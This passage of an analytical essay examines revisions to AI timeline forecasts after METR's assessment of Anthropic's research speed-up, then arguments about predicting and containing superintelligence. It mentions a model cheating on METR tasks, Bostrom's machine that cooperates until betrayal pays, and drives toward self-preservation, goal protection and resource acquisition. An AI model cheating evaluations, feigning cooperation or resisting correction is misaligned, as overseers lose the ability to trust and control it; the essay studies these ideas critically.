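In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so because of METR's new test suite, results from three new models, and shorter estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the required horizon by three removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take six to nine months at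 the doubling times he had been using. So perhaps a third to a half of his revision came from lowering the requirement.

The forecast still depended in good part on the assumption that growth will speed up. The longest 80% horizon on METR's tasks that April was 1.5 hours, so reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take a little over ten doublings. If each doubling took four months, that would take about 42 months, until autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier.

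In August the group added a method that doesn't need a time horizon. It uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup. The simple version assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially.

1. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, so (uplift − 1) is 1.
2. He thought it doubled every five months.
3. He thought that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20, so (uplift − 1) must reach 19.
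4. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the first step. A METR study had found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought these figures were too low because developers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as a lower bound, and the same calculation starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest an earlier date. In those surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so (uplift − 1) doubled every two months, or about every three and a half months after a correction for an unusually strong model.

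Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue extrapolation all gave him much the same date. He had guessed the parameters before working out the results, which is some protection against choosing them to fit a conclusion. But the authors acknowledge that they could still have been subconsciously biased, and Lifland did look at the simple model's results before choosing his uplift parameters. The three methods also share the later stages of the model, so their agreement is not evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

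### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

The story's dated details can be checked as time passes. The AI Futures Project compares each quantity it predicted with what happened and expresses the result as a pace relative to the story. At a pace of 75%, each month of the story takes 40 days. In April 2026 the group estimated the overall pace at about 65%, which would mean the automated coder arrives in 2028. In August it estimated 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Kokotajlo calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%.

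Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, carries a dispute over the 65% average. One side points out that it mostly reflected benchmark scores and the building of data centres, while the uplift from AI was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that date. One of its authors replied that the leading AI companies' revenue, graded at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it. Both sides have a point, but uplift matters most here because it causes everything after 2026 in the story.

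The August review also covers qualitative predictions. The forecasters thought their chapter on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. Their prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was roughly right, since the gap on Epoch AI's index was about four months. But as far as they could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects. The real companies' security was also worse than OpenBrain's. Their largest numerical error was in how much the public would care about AI, although they suspected their chosen survey measured this poorly.

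The AI Futures Project chose the measures and graded its own forecast. It was open about its failures, but someone with less at stake might have weighted the measures differently. Even a perfect grade would cover only the predictions for the period before AI takes over research.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The evidence that changed the forecast most came from METR. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and on 5 November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI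 use, along with benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old rate. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

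The estimate is less firm than its interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The top score on Epoch AI's public index has risen at a nearly constant rate since 2024, which is also some reason for caution. METR lists an unusually low growth rate at Anthropic before late 2025 among the reasons it may have overestimated the speed-up.

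Unreleased models account for part of the difference from public data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. A trend based on released models may therefore be several months out of date.

AI's share of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute hadn't caused it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the most capable internal model reported on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak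 evidence. If the staff were right, most of their productivity gain was lost before it reached the finished model, since the company's pace of progress had only doubled.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

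Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

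In one case, readers can compare what Anthropic published with what it told METR. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

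Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". All of them now thought the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI down much. They put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

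They estimated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is about 80% of the way from 1 to 1.9. This is a bigger effect than making every researcher 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power and because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. In Jones's model with λ at 0.6, speeding up software progress by a factor of 1.7 takes about 2.4 times as much research labour. They calculated that this put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, they had judged uplift to be well behind the story's schedule.

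They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
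| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can drive an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model in which AI's speed-up is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method, which discards the runs that disagree with new evidence, is less informative than it looks. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Discarding runs is sound when the model is basically right, but when the evidence is this surprising, the model may well be wrong, and the few surviving runs may fit only because they happened to have extreme parameters. The forecasters found that the date moved later when they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. They investigated why their model had missed but couldn't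 reach a strong conclusion.

The forecast also treats the 1.7 as known. METR said a figure as low as 1.3 wouldn't surprise it. If Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3, and AI were responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24. This is close to the forecast's figure of 1.2 for May, and would justify a much smaller revision.

### How other forecasters reacted

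Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not been on the team inside Anthropic, said that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Her comment, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, didn't give a new date. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and got nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027, which is close to the AI Futures Project's forecast.

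Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, had been known for arguing that the takeoff would be gradual. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now sees a risk of AI taking control within six to twelve months and wants companies to pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people have started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also thinks much of the movement was overdue. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 and then 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, so METR's 1.9 was a small step for anyone who had believed the company. METR added confirmation from outside the company. These forecasters were all responding to one report about one company, so their forecasts are not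 independent pieces of evidence.

### Benchmarks and the companies' real work

The best reason to doubt the new dates is Ramez Naam's finding, from the same month, that AI's 80% time horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the benchmark trend implies. Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of one working year for an automated coder. Naam's figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, which is almost 13 doublings short of that. The benchmark's figure is 33 times longer, which leaves fewer than eight doublings. At four months per doubling, the five extra doublings would delay the automated coder by about 20 months, and by more if Naam is right that the gap is growing.

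The group can answer that it no longer relies mainly on time horizons. Kokotajlo also chose his one-year requirement with METR's tidy tasks in mind, and might accept a shorter horizon on real ones. But the November revision is based on an index of benchmark scores, so the objection applies there too. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because the index emphasizes easily checked tasks. It also saw evidence that the index had at times understated growth in real-world effects, so the estimate could instead be too low.

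Both findings may be true. An AI system that often fails at routine work could still speed up research a lot if people can quickly recognise its good results and discard the rest. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps them and seldom contributes entirely by itself. With SAR, no human would be there to catch the failures, so Naam's figures are a stronger objection to an early date for SAR than to METR's estimate of the present speed-up.

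### Nineteen months of revisions

The forecasts concern different milestones, and one of them is a mode, so the last column matters.

| When | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | Mode |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Median |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | Median |
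| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Median |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | 2032 | Median |
| December 2025 | The model | Superintelligence | July 2034 | Representative date |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Median |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Median |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | End of 2028 | Median |
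| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | Probability |
| November 2026 | All authors | SAR | Probably in 2027 | Judgment |
| November 2026 | All authors | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Probability |

The superhuman coder milestone used in 2025 required a somewhat stronger system than the automated coder milestone that replaced it. SAR comes later than either, so if it arrives in 2027, coding must be fully automated by then. Lifland's expected date for full coding automation has therefore moved about two years later and then at least four and a half years earlier within nineteen months.

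Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something important, and the AI Futures Project explained its reasons each time. Its revisions went in both directions, whereas Musk has kept postponing his date. In December 2025 Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. Readers who remembered only "2032" missed most of the information in that forecast. An arrival in 2027 would fall near the early end of his range, so it would be surprising but would hardly refute the forecast.

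The causes of the revisions are more worrying than their size. The largest shift to a later date came from changes to the modelling, and the largest shift to an earlier one came mainly from a single report on one company, with most of the report's best evidence redacted. A forecast that moves three to five years when its authors reconsider how AI helps with coding can't be accurate to within a year or two. The date of superintelligence must be even more uncertain, because it also depends on how fast AI improves once it does the research, which no one has observed.

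The forecast of SAR in 2027 is specific enough that it could soon be proven wrong. But it assumes no substantial slowdown in AI development, and its authors are urging companies to slow down. If the companies do and SAR doesn't arrive in 2027, nobody will know whether it would have arrived without the slowdown.

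## What can be predicted about an agent smarter than the forecaster

Forecasters could correctly predict when superintelligence will arrive and still not know what it would do. Many writers think nobody can know this in advance, and most of them rely on an argument named after Vinge. The argument is good, but it supports a much narrower conclusion.

### Vinge's principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a reference website about making advanced AI safe, explains the argument using the chess program Deep Blue.

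1. Suppose you could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. You could then play chess by making the moves you predicted.
3. You would play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. Deep Blue plays better than you do, so you can't predict all of its moves.

The argument applies only where the forecaster cannot already play perfectly. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), most adults know the best moves, so no machine can outplay them. The argument also assumes that anyone who knows the right choice can carry it out. A tennis fan might know exactly where a champion will serve and still be unable to serve like that. For chess moves, proofs or chip designs, knowing the right choice is usually enough to carry it out.

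A weaker chess player can often predict most of a stronger player's moves, because many moves are nearly forced. But someone who guessed 90% of Deep Blue's moves would still be wrong about four times in a 40-move game, and playing those wrong guesses could easily lose the game.

One of Arbital's readers objected that a person could find Deep Blue's exact move by working through its program with pencil and paper. The reader is right in principle, but the article is about prediction "without machine aid". Deep Blue examined about 36 billion positions per move, at 200 million a second for about three minutes, and a person checking one position a second without sleeping would need more than 1,100 years. Anyone with a second computer could run a copy of Deep Blue and read off its move. This would help much less with a superintelligence, because the copy would also be a superintelligence, and people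 would want to know what it would do before they ran it.

Vinge's principle limits predictions about the choices of an agent that already outperforms the forecaster, not predictions about when superintelligence will arrive. The first such agent will come from the work of people and weaker machines. Even if AI better than any human researcher does the last part of that work, forecasters will need to estimate how fast it makes progress, not which experiments it chooses, and the principle doesn't prevent them from doing so.

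### Being sure of the winner and unsure of the next move

Suppose one chess player has a rating 1,000 points above another's. By the Elo formula, the weaker player's expected score, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)) ≈ 0.003

Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 1,000 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 0.003 per game, equivalent to one win in 317 games or one draw in 159. A spectator who knows only the ratings can be almost certain who will win. But the stronger player has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and a spectator who knows nothing about chess can only give each a 5% chance. A gap of 2,000 points would lower the weaker player's expected score to 0.00001, making the result more certain without helping the spectator guess the next move.

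Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines the term as the state of being less confident about an agent's exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. It rejects the idea that people are "epistemically helpless" when they think about anything smarter than themselves.

A forecaster can predict who will win a chess game without being able to predict the moves. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. You therefore assign the same probabilities to both players' next moves. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue, while you can hope to beat RandomBlue because it will sooner or later choose a bad move.

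A move that you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, the move is probably better than you realized, and you should expect to lose sooner. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

As Deep Blue gets stronger, its moves become harder to predict only up to a point. A novice who already has no idea what a good club player will do can't become much more uncertain when a world champion plays instead. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares Kasparov with a grandmaster who isn't a world championship contender. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell them apart, so he would guess the same next move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only which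 of them he expects to win.

### Why the forecaster has to know the goal

A rating predicts the winner only if the players are trying to win. In losing chess, a strong player would use their skill to get rid of all their own pieces, because that is how the variant is won. A grandmaster playing a child might want a long, enjoyable game and lose on purpose.

A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine. You can calculate that the ball will reach the bottom if you know the chance that it will bounce left or right at each point. To predict how Kasparov's game will end, you need to know that he is trying to win, not just the chance of each of his moves. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written the program to search for winning positions, even though they couldn't predict which moves it would find.

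People may not know a superintelligence's goal, and a wrong assumption about it would lead to confident but false predictions. For example, someone who assumed that GPT-5.6 Sol would try to solve METR's test tasks as intended would have been wrong about the attempts in which it cheated.

Even when the agent's goal is known, a forecaster can predict its success only if it is much better than whatever opposes it. If two equally strong superintelligences wanted incompatible things, a human spectator would be as unsure of the winner as of the moves. The outcome must also depend mostly on skill, since an excellent poker player can easily lose a single hand.

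An agent's rating may also be misleading, as it was when the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat the Go program KataGo. His wins show that "the smarter agent wins" is an empirical claim that can fail when the weaker side finds a flaw, though they don't refute Vingean uncertainty.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In chess, it is clear what counts as playing well. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extends the argument beyond chess to intelligence in general. He offers a short proof of unpredictability, which he defines as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals.

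1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

This argument is reasonable as a claim about every decision, but it doesn't show that any particular decision is unpredictable. A person could be sure that a superintelligence asked to add two and two in an honest arithmetic test would answer four, without being as intelligent as it is. Yampolskiy accepts that people may predict its actions better than chance. He suggests, only as a simple heuristic, estimating how much an agent will surprise an observer from the difference in intelligence between them. If a novice chess player already can't follow a club player's moves, surprise probably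 doesn't keep growing in proportion to that difference.

He concludes that unpredictability will make it impossible for AI ever to be 100% safe, which engineers can't promise for a bridge either. The conclusion doesn't follow from the proof, because people can often restrict what a system does without predicting its exact choices. Someone who has no idea what a chess program will play can still be sure that it won't move a rook diagonally, because the software running the game rejects illegal moves. A superintelligence might find a way around such restrictions, but that would take a separate argument.

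Yampolskiy also mentions computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that, for some processes, there is no faster way to learn the result than to run every step. Wolfram's examples include cellular automata, grids of cells that change colour according to simple rules. But Yampolskiy also cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that they could predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these systems while ignoring the fine detail. This is encouraging for forecasters who care about outcomes, although cellular automata don't try to outwit the forecaster, as a smarter agent might.

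### What the halting problem rules out

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses a 1936 result from computer science. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that some questions about computation have no general solution. One is whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, known as the halting problem. Some programs are easy to judge, but no procedure gives the correct answer for every program and input.

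Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether anyone could write a checker that examines any program and its input and correctly decides whether running the program would harm people.

1. Suppose such a checker exists and always gives an answer.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation from the world, and then does something that harms people.
3. The new program causes harm only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
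4. Give the new program to the checker. If the answer is "harmful", T stops. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for every program, which is impossible. So no such checker exists.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. It concludes that no algorithm can determine in general whether the superintelligence would harm people, so no procedure could be guaranteed to contain it while still letting it do everything harmless.

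The proof is sound, but it rules out only a method that works for every program. A programmer can see in seconds that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. The proof doesn't rule out establishing the same for a particular, far more complicated program. A checker may also answer "don't know". Owners who ran only the programs it had proved harmless would reject some useful ones, but they would never have to solve the halting problem.

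Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They describe formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that software has a desired property, as in train scheduling. They think it can't help with superintelligence because it works only for very restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would use a general programming language and respond to the whole world. This is a good practical objection, but programmers have written verifiable software in general languages, including the core of an operating system. The harder problem would be to define "harms people" mathematically and describe the world well enough.

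"Busy beavers" are very small programs that do as much work as possible before stopping. Before 2024, the best known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and researchers had been unable to analyze about 40 others. An online collaboration then settled all the remaining cases and proved that no five-state program runs longer before stopping. They did this by working through individual programs, since there is still no general method for such questions. Some six-state programs lead to mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve, so even very small programs can be too hard to predict in practice.

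The proof doesn't depend on intelligence either. No general checker can decide whether an arbitrary phone app is harmful, yet people use phones every day and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on the machine's power and adaptability, which play no part in the proof.

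"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" also concludes that people might not know when a superintelligent machine had arrived. It relies on Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. But the theorem only rules out a method that decides such a property for every possible program from its code alone. Testers can still observe what a particular machine does, and the theorem gives no reason to expect superintelligence earlier or later.

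### Popper on predicting future knowledge

Philosophers were arguing about the limits of forecasting before Vinge wrote about superintelligence. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued against thinkers who claimed to have found the laws of history. Herbert Marcuse's review, *Historical Laws*, summarises Popper's main argument that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict the course of history because nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.

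The usual reason for the second premise is that anyone who could predict tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. A physicist who predicted the full theory of relativity in 1890 would have discovered it then. This argument closely resembles Vinge's principle, with future scientists in place of the stronger chess player.

If the argument ruled out predicting dates, it would apply to AGI as well as to superintelligence, provided that building AGI requires new ideas. It would also have applied to Deep Blue. Chess programmers still had many technical problems to solve in 1983, but a forecaster who didn't know the solutions could have drawn a line through the ratings available that year and got a date only about two years too early. Similarly, someone can estimate that algorithms will become three times as efficient next year without knowing any of the new algorithms. Popper's premise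 is convincing about the content of a discovery but much less so about the pace of progress or the date when people will reach a measurable goal.

Forecasters can't always make that separation. If AGI needs a missing insight, as LeCun thinks, there may be no steady pace to extrapolate, either below human level or above it.

*Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's explanation that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them. He thought social scientists could still predict that certain things would happen under certain conditions. On this reading, superintelligence would change only how unpredictable history is. If machines made a century's worth of discoveries in a few years, new knowledge would influence almost everything that happened in that time. Detailed predictions about those years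 would then be much less reliable, as they already were for a century of ordinary human progress.

### The air conditioner and the 11th century

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A novice playing a strong chess program such as Deep Blue can follow the game, because both sides use the same pieces and rules, but can't imagine everything the program might play. The program is therefore uncontainable on the board for the novice. It is easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

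Yudkowsky describes a stronger version, in which a person in the 11th century wants to cool their house. They might not think of running cold river water over the surfaces inside, but they would understand why it could work if someone suggested it. A modern air conditioner compresses a vapour until it is hot, lets the heat escape outdoors as the vapour turns to liquid, and then lets the liquid evaporate indoors at low pressure, which cools the air. The 11th-century person doesn't know how pressure affects a liquid's boiling point, or that electricity can drive a pump, so they could study the machine's whole blueprint and not recognise it as a way to cool a house.

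A superintelligence that knew facts people didn't could have plans of this kind. People might not think of these plans and, even if they saw them in advance, might not recognise them as effective. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that people would then have trouble setting a low upper limit on what the agent could achieve. Physical laws rule out some plans, but the 11th-century reader would also have had firm beliefs about what was impossible, and some would have been wrong.

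The reader could still reasonably expect the house to become cooler if they knew that the designer wanted a cool house and had succeeded at everything else. They could also learn how the machine works from someone willing to explain it, or switch it on and feel the air. So the example supports the idea that people might be unable to understand a superintelligence's methods beforehand, but not that they could never understand them.

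The comparison with the 11th century also assumes that people today are missing equally important facts. That seems likely in a complicated subject such as human psychology, and less likely in one with few possibilities, such as noughts and crosses, where the best moves are already known. Yudkowsky points out that even there, a machine could win by getting onto the internet and paying a bystander to punch its opponent. People who predict an agent's behaviour from the rules of a game assume that the agent can't act outside those rules.

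A system that is worse than people overall can still surprise them, because it may search among possibilities that people rarely consider. Yudkowsky thinks this explains most stories of AI programs doing unexpected things. Unpredictable methods are therefore weak evidence that a machine has passed human level.

### Predicting behaviour from goals

If forecasters can predict outcomes better than actions, they need a way to find out what a superintelligence would want. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that they can't infer this from its intelligence alone. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so forecasters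 can't use it alone to predict which ones people will build.

Bostrom suggests predicting the machine's goals from how it was made. If its designers can reliably give it a particular goal, a forecaster who knows what they want can predict what it will pursue. If people make it by copying a human brain into a computer, it may inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them.

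In an older comment on Vinge's work, which Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggested that forecasters could list the values that influential people would probably hold when the first superintelligence appeared. For each value, they could work out which state of the world would satisfy it best, then predict that the world would settle into one of those states. This works only if those people succeed in putting their values into the machine. If they fail, the actual outcome may not be among the predicted states.

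Arbital suggests that forecasters could also learn from an agent's past actions. If many of them led to the same kind of result, forecasters could guess that the agent wanted that result and expect more of it. But an agent may behave well while it depends on people and differently once it doesn't. Bostrom describes a machine that cooperates with people as long as that is the best way to get more digits of pi, then attacks them when destroying them would work better. Its earlier cooperation would fit both that goal and a sincere wish to help.

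### Resources, survival and other useful things

Forecasters may be able to predict some of what a smarter agent will do without knowing its final goal, because many different goals require some of the same things, such as energy and computing power. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine. People might have no idea what it was for, but if they saw superconducting cables, they could guess that its designer wanted to move electricity efficiently.

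In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) applied this idea to AI, arguing that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, avoid being harmed, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" and said that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

Bostrom developed a similar list and called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The reasoning for a machine that wants to calculate digits of pi goes as follows.

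- If someone switches it off, it will calculate no more digits. So it has a reason to survive.
- If someone changes its goal, its future self will stop calculating. It therefore has a reason to protect the goal.
- Better algorithms and greater intelligence would let it calculate faster, which gives it a reason to improve itself and its technology.
- More matter and energy would let it build more computers, so it has a reason to acquire resources.

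The same reasoning applies to many other goals, even some that seem modest. Bostrom considers a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the machine would continue if checking carried no penalty and there was no better use for the resources. A reasonable penalty for each check would stop it fairly soon.

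Bostrom predicts that a superintelligence without serious rivals would probably spread through space in all directions, using self-copying probes, at some fraction of the speed of light. After the first probe, expansion would take very little effort, so even a slight use for the extra resources could make it worthwhile. This is a specific forecast about an agent whose goals are unknown, but it assumes that the agent has no serious rivals, that the technology is possible, and that the agent has some use for more material.

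He also lists exceptions to the other predictions. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises, or might not need more intelligence if it could get good advice. Rivals could make expansion pointless or dangerous. He stresses that convergence doesn't make specific actions easy to predict, because a superintelligence could pursue resources or safety by means nobody has thought of. In an essay published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, the philosopher John Danaher concludes that the thesis makes superintelligent behaviour "slightly more predictable".

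### Whether an agent would pursue what is useful

The philosopher Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. A superintelligence that wanted only to deliver a bottle of milk as quickly as possible would have no reason to acquire a power station first.

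A common reply is that such things would require very little sacrifice from a superintelligence. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants. If forecasters know nothing about its desires, they can't assume that it wouldn't mind interrupting its calculations to collect resources.

Gallow tests the thesis with a model in which the agent's desires are random. The model assigns a random value to each complete way the world could turn out, independently of the others. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, so acquiring resources has no general advantage over leaving them alone.

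The model does produce some biases when the agent has more options. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions with more certain results, and it tends to preserve its desires. For example, suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them, after which it will certainly choose A. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps them with a probability of two thirds.

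The agent tends to keep its options open for a similar reason. Suppose it is offered one prize a day for five days and can take only one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is only a one-in-five chance that it will take the first rather than wait.

Gallow shows that favoring options that lead to more choices isn't the same as wanting to survive. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that leaves it no further choices or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Roulette can lead to many more choices, so in this model the agent is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

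These results refute the idea that intelligence alone makes an agent seek resources. They are weaker evidence about the machines people will build, because nobody tries to give a machine random desires about complete histories of the world. Companies want systems that solve more problems, earn more money or answer more questions. An agent with an open-ended goal like these would usually benefit from more resources, while an agent with a small task and a deadline usually wouldn't. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that desires are random, but thinks it reasonable to expect that training an AI for a task would make it more likely to want to do that task.

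A forecaster who predicts that a superintelligence will seize resources needs evidence about its goals, how much it would gain, and what people or rival machines could do to stop it. Gallow wants researchers to investigate which desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. Once forecasters have a reasonable idea of what an agent wants, Omohundro's list can help them identify what it would gain from more power.

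## Limits on what a superintelligence could do

A forecaster who knew a superintelligence's goals would still need to know how far it could achieve them. Extrapolation is little help, because tests based on human performance cannot measure ability above that level. Forecasters can look for upper bounds instead. A bound from physics or mathematics applies to any machine, so forecasters don't need to understand how it works. For example, no machine can send a message from Earth to Mars in less than three minutes, however intelligent it is. How useful a bound is depends on how far above human ability it lies.

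### Energy and the speed of light

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules of heat at room temperature. At that minimum, a one-gigawatt power station could supply the energy for about 3.5 × 10^29 erasures a second. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, the figure Erdil uses, and a computer has to erase 10,000 bits for each operation, the power station could run the equivalent of 35 billion brains.

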